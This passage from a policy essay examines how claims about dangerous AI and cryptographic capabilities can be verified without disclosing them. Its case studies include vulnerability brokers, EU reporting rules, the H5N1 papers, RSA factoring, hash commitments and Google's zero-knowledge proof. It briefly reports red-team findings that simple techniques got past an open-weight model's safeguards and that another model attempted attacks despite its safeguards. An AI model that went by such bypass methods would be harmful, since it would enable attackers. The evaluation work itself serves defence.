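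- A broker that can't leak does better than CERT/CC when few people would report flaws for free, and worse when many would.
- A public body that pays finders and tells all users does better than either, provided that free reports are rare enough to make paying worthwhile.

Paying researchers helps because it makes them try harder, so they are more likely to win the race and the hacker is discouraged from trying. The damage comes from charging for the warning and, above all, from leaking.

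These results depend on specific formulas, some of which Kannan and Telang chose to keep the mathematics manageable. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that leaking does the broker no harm, but researchers might stop selling to a broker they caught leaking. Kannan and Telang present no evidence that iDefense ever leaked a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative is closer to the broker that doesn't leak, though its parent company's customers would have less reason to pay if everyone got protection at the same time.

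Funding doesn't always make an intermediary serve its funder. Google pays for Project Zero, whose public table includes deadlines that Google missed. An intermediary that both confirmed dangerous AI capabilities and sold protection against them would find it harder to stay impartial. Every alarming confirmation would bring it customers, so it would have a reason to confirm claims too readily.

### Governments that receive the secret

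A government can use a secret flaw to protect its own systems or to break into someone else's, and it doesn't need to buy the secret if it can legally require people to hand it over. Firms in China must report flaws to the government, so a MAPP partner there may want to keep Microsoft's secret but be unable to.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws in their digital products that attackers are exploiting. The rule covers products from baby monitors to computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting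 Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source software must report too, to the extent that they help develop the products.

The report goes to the security response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, in most cases, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, the national team must then promptly share it with its counterparts wherever the product is available. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that national teams may also pass some information to the authorities that enforce product rules.

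Many people may therefore learn of a flaw before there is a patch. A report about a product available in all 27 member states would normally reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each of the 28 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one would leak it. Any of the governments involved might also be tempted to use the flaw before it is fixed.

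The main reply is that the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. Those attackers would learn nothing from a leak, although it could help others. A flaw that somebody is already exploiting is also less useful to an intelligence agency, because defenders may notice it at any moment. In return, national teams can warn potential victims days or weeks earlier.

To guard against sharing too widely, the first national team to receive a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances if it has good cybersecurity reasons. This could prevent a leak, but it also lets one country's team decide which other countries must wait. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell how often teams will use this power or whether reports will leak.

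Governments can also influence an intermediary by working closely with it. *CERT, Tor, and Disclosure Coordination*, a 2014 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, asked who could still coordinate disclosure after a talk about the anonymity network Tor disappeared from the programme of the Black Hat security conference. It quoted the CERT Division as saying that it worked closely with the US Department of Homeland Security towards "mutually set goals", which included data collection. The post didn't accuse CERT of wrongdoing, but it expressed doubt that any truly neutral party existed when governments were spending so much on cyberwar. CERT/CC staff later told the blog that they still coordinated disclosures. A finder who shares the post's doubt about neutrality may not feel safe using even an honest coordinator.

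### What a confirmation is worth

Readers can estimate the harm from capture by working out how much a confirmation should change their minds. Suppose a reader thinks a developer's claim has a 30% chance of being true, and an honest but imperfect checker confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 100 similar claims, the checker would confirm 27 of the 30 true ones and 7 of the 70 false ones. After a confirmation, the reader should therefore be 27/34, or about 79%, confident that the claim is true.

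Now suppose there is a probability c that the checker is captured and confirms everything. The chance that the claim is true, given a confirmation, becomes

P(true | confirmed) = 0.3 · [c + 0.9(1 − c)] / (0.3 · [c + 0.9(1 − c)] + 0.7 · [c + 0.1(1 − c)])

| Chance of capture | Belief after a confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 52% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even a 10% chance of capture makes a confirmation much less reliable, because an honest checker confirms so few false claims. At a 30% chance, the checker would confirm about 28 true claims and 26 false ones, so only slightly more than half of the confirmed claims would be true.

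Better tests can't fully make up for the risk of capture. If a checker made no mistakes when honest but had a 30% chance of being captured, its confirmation would raise belief in the claim to only 59%. The imperfect checker that nobody has captured is much more useful.

In this example, a captured checker never refuses to confirm a claim, so a refusal is equally informative whether the chance of capture is zero or 30%. Either way, readers' belief in the claim falls to about 5%. But readers benefit only if they hear about refusals, and a developer that pays for the check may insist on keeping them private.

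A government might instead want a checker to stay silent, for example because the government hopes to use the capability itself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a checker is under orders to confirm nothing. A confirmation would still raise belief to 79%, but silence would lower it only to 15%, rather than 5%.

A checker's record can help reveal capture. An honest checker would confirm about 34% of claims like these, so it would confirm five unrelated ones in a row less than 0.5% of the time. After such a run, a reader who had thought capture was 30% likely should be about 99% sure of it. In practice the evidence would be weaker, since developers would mostly submit claims they expected to pass.

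A second checker helps most if it depends on different people from the first. If two checkers each have an independent 30% chance of capture and both confirm the claim, belief in the claim rises to 73%. If they share a funder that has captured either both or neither, the second confirmation raises belief only from 52% to 55%.

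## How far is a dangerous capability like a software flaw?

CERT/CC and other coordinators developed their methods for software flaws, which a maker can fix and then discuss freely. A secret about what an AI model can do is similar enough that some of those methods apply. Most of the differences affect how an intermediary must work, but the lack of a patch for a dangerous capability is a more basic problem.

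### Where the comparison holds

Publishing a working exploit for a software flaw helps attackers, and so does publishing a description of the scaffold that got the best results from a model.

Early notice of either a dangerous capability or a software flaw also helps defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic is describing its own programme, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it, but the partners clearly had work to do with the extra time.

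Outsiders can discover a software flaw or a dangerous capability without a leak. AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A rival could therefore match Mythos Preview's hacking ability without stealing anything or even trying to build a hacking model.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reviews earlier research on when disclosure improves security. Among the researchers it cites, Shapiro and Siegel concluded that whether disclosure helps depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous capability can't be fixed, though both become less secret over time.

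### No patch, and a single owner

Software patches are relatively easy to make, usually solve the problem completely and reach users through automatic updates, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Once most users have the patch, publishing details of the flaw does little harm. There is no patch for a model's ability to write exploits. The developer can add safeguards, and software makers can fix each flaw the model finds, but neither stops someone else from training a model with the same ability.

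Part of the analogy therefore fails, because "patch, then publish" doesn't set an end date for a capability embargo. The rule is also becoming less effective for software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. With $1,000 of computing, the model could work out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and attack anyone who opened a malicious web page. It compromised six recent releases of Firefox this way.

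Unlike many software flaws, a dangerous AI capability is discovered by the same developer that owns the model and sells access to it, so no independent finder can publish the evidence if the developer stalls. Governments may also want developers to keep a capability secret for longer. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites a report that the White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos because of national security concerns.

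An intermediary can still work under these conditions, but it loses its usual leverage. CERT/CC can publish a flaw on day 45 because it has the finder's report. Before the first test, an intermediary checking a model would need to get the developer's permission to publish the result. Otherwise the developer could keep an unwelcome result secret.

### Many runs of a changing model

A coordinator can often confirm a software flaw by making the program crash once, but a model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a tester has to repeat the task. In late April, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Two identical models that each succeeded a quarter of the time would get different scores in about 79% of such ten-run comparisons, so this result doesn't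 show which model is better.

Rare successes take more runs to detect. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models, so 29 runs would cost about $2,500, which is affordable. The main change to the design is that a confirmation should state the number of runs as well as the number of successes.

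A model's measured ability to find flaws also depends on what testers give it. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview sometimes without the target's source code and sometimes without a running copy of the target. The model did worse without the running copy, even when the flaw was purely in the code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. An intermediary that gave the model only source code would underestimate its ability.

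Developers also keep changing the model. AISI's first tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the company network in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3, and completed the industrial simulation that the early one had failed to complete. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two identical models that succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the research group Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, also found the newer version much stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were talking about the early version.

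Security advisories deal with this problem by listing the affected versions of a program, and a confirmation could likewise name the version of the model. However, the same version may be able to do more next month if somebody writes a better scaffold. A confirmation should therefore include a date, and readers should treat it as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Checking also requires access to the model. A coordinator can usually get its own copy of a flawed program, but a withheld model runs on computers that the developer or its vendors control. The developer could watch the tests or substitute a different version. Access can be difficult even when a model is about to become public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on only a selection of tests because of how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3. The checker's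 dependence on the company it is checking is a serious design problem, but it doesn't make checking impossible.

### When could a capability embargo end?

Anthropic can publish each exploit it withheld in April once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. It is harder to say when it would be safe to release the model itself, or the methods that get the most out of it.

An embargo could end when defences are in place. This fits the reason for withholding, but somebody has to decide when defenders have done enough. An intermediary could choose a list of important programs in advance, run the model on them every month, and end the embargo when the model finds few new flaws it can exploit. The embargo might never end, however, because developers keep writing new code with new flaws.

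Defenders were still busy more than six months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people had begun to speak of "Black October" after an onslaught of critical vulnerability disclosures. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to attacks were strained. Lambert thinks this "seems like the system working", since more people were trying to fix the internet. But an embargo that lasted until defences were finished would still have been in force.

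The embargo could instead end when other models reach the same level, because attackers then gain less from the withheld evidence. This is easier to check, because an intermediary can give both models the same tests. But it also matters whether attackers can use the other model. An attacker couldn't simply switch to GPT-5.5, for example, because, according to Axios, OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version and gave looser versions only to vetted defenders.

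An attacker can switch to an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it competes with the model's maker, Z.ai, but UK AISI and CAISI had reported a similar result: Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A comparable open-weight model is therefore a better reason to end an embargo than a comparable model whose developer controls access.

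### How long the Mythos Preview secret lasted

Axios reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to release a model with similar hacking abilities in 6 to 18 months. AISI published its GPT-5.5 result about three weeks later, but it had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, so the result makes the forecast look worse than it was. On Epoch AI's combined score, the version that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

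That lead was in writing exploits. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Companies in Glasswing reported many more flaws after they got the model, but Anthropic's free credits also paid for more searching. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some of its ability to find flaws may never have been secret. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

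Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed the simulated company network in 1 of 10 runs, just over three months after the Mythos Preview announcement. It was much weaker at writing exploits. When the two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so for about 20.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai planned to hold back the downloadable version for two weeks of safety checks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

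Other tests put GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a hacking score of 160 in October, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models overall.

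By Anthropic's account, anyone could download a comparable model about five months after the announcement, though the best downloadable model was still slightly behind on Epoch AI's scores after six and a half months. Both are consistent with AISI's July estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an April commentary by the law firm CMS, had mentioned fears that open-weight models would catch up within six months, which turned out to be about right.

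An intermediary could reasonably set a review at about six months. That is longer than the 90 days Project Zero gives software makers, but far from an indefinite embargo. The six-month figure is based on one model and one kind of capability, and AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

New models complicate this because an intermediary would have to manage several overlapping embargoes, and the oldest would often cover a model its developer had already surpassed. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, before any open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview, and by October the best closed models scored 171. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red-teaming for Glasswing, had predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" next to newer models.

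### Biology and the H5N1 papers

An intermediary can test a software exploit by running it on an isolated machine and then wiping the machine, but it can't safely test whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen by letting the novice try. Testers have to use proxies, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and then argue about how well these predict the help a model would give with a real pathogen.

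There is also no quick fix to distribute. A new vaccine takes months to develop and produce, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. The end conditions for hacking therefore work badly in biology. Defences might not be ready for years, and if an open-weight model reached the same level first, the danger would spread before anyone was better protected.

Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011. That September, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands announced at a conference that it had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between humans, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using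 Pathogens*.

Fouchier had sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of advisers with no legal power over publication, to review both. In December it became public that the board had recommended publishing the papers without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the plan to give those details to certain authorised researchers. The board's chair said the board didn't intend to keep the details from anyone with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

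The plan failed within months. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials calling for full publication. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

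People have given different reasons for the reversal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) said that the board had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. *One Study, Two Paths* also reports a consensus on the board that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But Ken Berns, a board member, says there that selective sharing proved unworkable because there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Both explanations can be true, and if Berns is right, the board recommended selective sharing before anyone had agreed to run it.

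The board read two secret papers and announced its advice without releasing them. An intermediary that only confirmed an AI developer's claim would have a similar job, and wouldn't need to send the evidence to laboratories around the world. But the board could judge the papers without repeating the experiments, whereas an AI intermediary would have to test the model. And a third of the members who voted opposed publishing Fouchier's full methods even after reading them.

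## Can a claim be proved without handing over the secret?

The biosecurity board had to read the H5N1 papers before it could advise on them. For some claims, though, no outsider needs to see the secret, because its holder can publish something else that is safe to share and easy to check.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published nothing of this kind when they announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

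The statement doesn't name the affected cryptography or estimate how much easier an attack has become, so outsiders have nothing to check. The agreement of two competitors offers some reassurance, as does their claim that a government announcement three days earlier referred to the same discoveries.

### Answers that anyone can check

RSA encryption relies on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number, meaning find the two primes, can read the messages it protects. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. These numbers don't protect any messages, so publishing their factors harms nobody.

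In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and said it evenly divided RSA-260, a 260-digit number from the RSA Factoring Challenge list. Confirming this took one division, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored the larger RSA-896 16 days later.

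*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and both of its factors, so a reader can start checking them by hand. The factors begin with 6366 and 6472. Since 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, their product should begin with 4120, and RSA-896 does. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so their product should end in 391, and RSA-896 does. Wrong factors could pass both checks, but they would fail the full multiplication, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

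Checking a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 shows that it is correct, but not how it was found. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American reported that the factorization seemingly involved no AI. A later article on the Czech site Root.cz, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reported that graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents had helped.

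*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that for RSA-896, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Readers can't confirm those figures, or how much of the work Claude did, from the factors alone. The result also doesn't mean that ordinary RSA keys, which usually have at least 2,048 bits, are about to fail. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial monitoring site, roughly estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number by the same general method would take 35 billion times as much work.

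Someone other than the developer has to choose the problem. Otherwise the developer could multiply two primes and claim that its model had factored the product.

Cryptographers already use such challenges to dismiss false alarms. In the discussion *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?* (2023), one participant advised readers to ignore anyone who claimed to break 2,048-bit RSA without giving the factors of a challenge number. The participant would also accept a digital signature made with such a number, which would prove the ability without revealing even the factors.

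Anthropic and OpenAI might not have been able to produce an answer like this, because a weakness can be real even when exploiting it would take more computing power than anyone has. Anthropic's earlier results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, are an extreme case. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to carry out the attack on the smallest versions of the standards. The result matters because it changes how fast the computing power an attack needs grows as the systems are scaled up. Anthropic had no short answer to publish as proof, so it shared the mathematics and the cryptographers studied it.

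An intermediary could set a similar challenge for hacking by putting a secret random number on a fully updated computer and asking the developer to read it remotely. A correct answer would be good evidence of a break-in. But the computer's owner could record everything the developer sent, and the recording would probably contain the exploit. Factoring is unusually convenient because the answer reveals so little about the method.

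### Fingerprints of hidden documents

A developer that can't safely disclose anything can still commit to a particular document by publishing the document's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The hash function Anthropic uses, SHA-3-512, produces 128 characters in the usual notation whether the text is a sentence or a book. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint.

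A good commitment has to be binding, meaning that nobody can find a second document with the same hash, so the developer can't later swap in a better one. It also has to be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the document from the hash.

Hiding fails when the document is easy to guess. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of either "Our model can factor RSA-2048" or "Our model cannot factor RSA-2048". A reader can hash both sentences and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the document before hashing it and publishes

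c = H(r ‖ m)

where m is the document, r is the random string, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. If r has 128 random bits, the reader would have to try up to 2^128 strings for each guess. The developer reveals r along with the document.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of these commitments on its vulnerability dashboard, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each commitment is the hash of a report on one finding. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after sending the report to the software's maintainers, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the report, hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

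Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the flaw's location, a technical description and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. The list doesn't include a random string. The omission probably does little harm, because guessing the contents would require the exact wording of a technical report, and anyone who knew that much would already know the flaw. But some entries may contain very little text, and adding a random string would take almost no effort.

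Suppose that in January Anthropic reveals a report that matches a hash from the November ledger. Anyone who saved the ledger on 2 November can be confident that Anthropic had that exact report by then. They can't be sure it had the report any earlier, because the "date committed" beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

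A hash also can't show that the document is true, since a mistaken report can be hashed just as well as a correct one. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if, for example, it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known. In November it lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. The total of 7,349 entries is therefore not a count of separate, real flaws. Outside security firms have checked some of the findings by hand, which provides evidence of whether those findings are correct that the hashes can't.

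Commitments can also mislead if their author reveals only the flattering ones. Someone could hash a hundred different predictions of an election result, then reveal only the correct one after the vote. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes from the ledger helps because readers can count the entries Anthropic never reveals.

But the company still has to reveal the others on time. In June, the security firm VulnCheck noted that 168 findings would reach their 90-day deadline within 30 days, and called this "the real test". VulnCheck also found that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed only 202 as fixed. A delay in updating the records could explain the mismatch, but checking the hashes wouldn't show whether it does.

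Anthropic and OpenAI could have added a hash with random padding to their December statement with almost no effort or risk. The hash would have let the public check later that the companies hadn't rewritten their findings since, though it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to believe the companies on the day of the statement.

### Google's hidden circuits

A zero-knowledge proof can provide evidence immediately. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it.

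For example, suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look the same, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1/2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben should believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. Modern versions replace the conversation with a file that anyone can check.

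In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used this method for a secret about elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments and much web traffic. A user's private key is a huge number, and the public key is a point on a curve, calculated from that number. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work backwards from the point to the number. A large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one. The size required affects how long everyone has to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

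In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claimed that a quantum computer able to break elliptic curve cryptography could be much smaller than people had thought. One of their two designs needed at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, basic operations that largely determine the running time. The other needed 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates.

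They estimated that either design would run on fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. A machine that had done half the work in advance could find a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to steal the money before the payment went through.

Google kept its circuits secret. A circuit here is the list of operations for adding two points on the curve, a step that the full algorithm performs 28 times. The rest of the algorithm was well known, so readers could work out the total from the cost of one addition. For the design with fewer qubits, it is approximately

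28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates

where 3 × 2^16 is the cost of looking up values in a table for each addition. This is within the 90 million that Google claimed.

Google wrote a program to check the circuits and ran it in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program on secret input and produces a proof that the program really gave the stated result. The program did four things:

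1. It computed the circuit's hash, which Google published.
2. It used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 test inputs that were effectively random.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuits use only a limited set of quantum operations.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked that they were within the stated limits.

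Google couldn't simply choose inputs that its circuit handled well, because any change to the circuit would change the inputs too.

Passing 9,024 tests doesn't prove that a circuit is always right. If it gives a wrong answer on a fraction e of all inputs, it passes every test with probability (1 − e)^9024:

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all the tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 2^130 |
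| 0.1% | About 0.01% |
| 0.01% | About 41% |

A cheat with a 0.01% chance of passing could keep trying, making small, harmless changes to the circuit to get new test inputs each time. A circuit wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass after about 8,300 attempts on average. With a circuit wrong on 1% of inputs, the cheat would never succeed in practice.

Babbush and colleagues therefore claimed only that their circuits were correct on at least 99% of inputs. That is good enough for an attack, because errors on 1% of inputs make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time. The proof didn't cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

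### The case for hiding them

Google had good reasons to publish its estimates of the computing resources the attack needs. People who think it needs a much larger machine than it does may put off replacing their cryptography, which takes years. But details of the circuits would mainly help someone who wanted to carry out the attack. Babbush and colleagues argued that software security practice also allows longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix.

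Cryptocurrencies are worth something only while people trust them, so a frightening estimate published without evidence could have pushed prices down even if it were false. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explained that the proof let others verify the claim "without providing a roadmap for bad actors". Google had also consulted the US government, and Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow its example.

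Craig Gidney, who found the main improvement, had originally planned to publish it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he put the chance of a dangerous quantum computer within years at more than 10%, though not more than 50%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have switched in time. Google could also publish the circuits later if secrecy proved pointless, but it could not make them secret again once they were published.

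The weakness of this case is that nobody could use the circuits in 2026, so keeping them secret would protect people only if the secret lasted until someone built a large enough quantum computer.

### A forged proof and a rival circuit

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a deliberately forged proof that it had an even better circuit, and Google's original checking software accepted it. The circuit supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that it actually performed almost six million.

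The forgery exploited mistakes in the program that checked the circuit. One let a circuit perform resource-intensive operations without the program counting them. Another allowed steps that a real quantum computer couldn't carry out. The cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had accepted a secret input, but the program should have rejected that input.

Google repaired the program, and Trail of Bits said that the scientific claims were unaffected. Until the repair, though, readers couldn't tell from the published files alone whether Google had a real circuit or had cheated in the same way. A dishonest developer would have chosen a more believable number than zero. Keegan Ryan, who made the forgery, found the mistakes only because Google had released its simulator and clear instructions for producing a proof. If Google had kept the program secret as well, the mistakes might have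 remained.

Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. This can be an improvement, since many people can inspect a public program without seeing the secret. But someone has to inspect it carefully, which most readers of the original announcement couldn't have done.

Others soon developed comparable circuits. About two months after Google's paper, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), with full details of circuits that nearly matched Google's, using slightly more qubits but fewer Toffoli gates. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reported that an open challenge had produced a circuit that used fewer gates and fewer qubits than either Google's or Schrottenloher's.

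| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Schrottenloher's figures come from *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). The teams count some operations differently, so small differences in the table don't mean much. The trend continued into November, when *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs that needed 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for the whole algorithm, less than half of Google's lower figure.

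Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and admitted that Google's team hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a more efficient way to multiply on a quantum computer, and multiplication is the part of adding two points that uses the most resources. Anyone who read that paper could connect it to the announcement, as Schrottenloher did.

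Gidney now thinks that researchers should simply publish such results, for three reasons:

- Announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be a large part of finding it. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.
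- A proof tells criminals and hostile governments exactly whom to threaten for the secret.

The episode fits the first two reasons but is weak evidence for them, because Schrottenloher had already co-written a paper on the same problem and might have found the circuits anyway. These drawbacks also come mostly from announcing a secret. A developer that announced the same result without proof would also attract attention, although sceptics could ignore the claim more easily. The third reason matters less for AI models, since the company that holds Mythos Preview is already publicly known.

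Gidney's reasons don't undermine the main benefit of the proof, which was that defenders had reliable figures for two months before anyone published a circuit. That benefit was small here because no attack was possible yet, but it would be larger for an ability that attackers could use the same week.

### Sealed computers

Google's method could in principle prove that a secret file takes over a particular program. The checking program would simulate a computer, open the file and test whether the attack worked. Babbush and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had shown such proofs to be feasible for flaws already public.

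Proving what an AI model can do would take far more computing than Google's proof, which covered a run of several billion steps. If a model performs 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and a hacking test uses 100 million tokens, the larger of AISI's two budgets, the test requires 2 × 10^19 operations. That is billions of times the number of steps in Google's run, although the two kinds of step aren't directly comparable and specialised proof systems would narrow the gap.

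A secure enclave is a cheaper alternative. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read it. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the software running inside, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. In a test where the developer wants to hide its model and an intermediary wants to hide its questions, they could proceed as follows:

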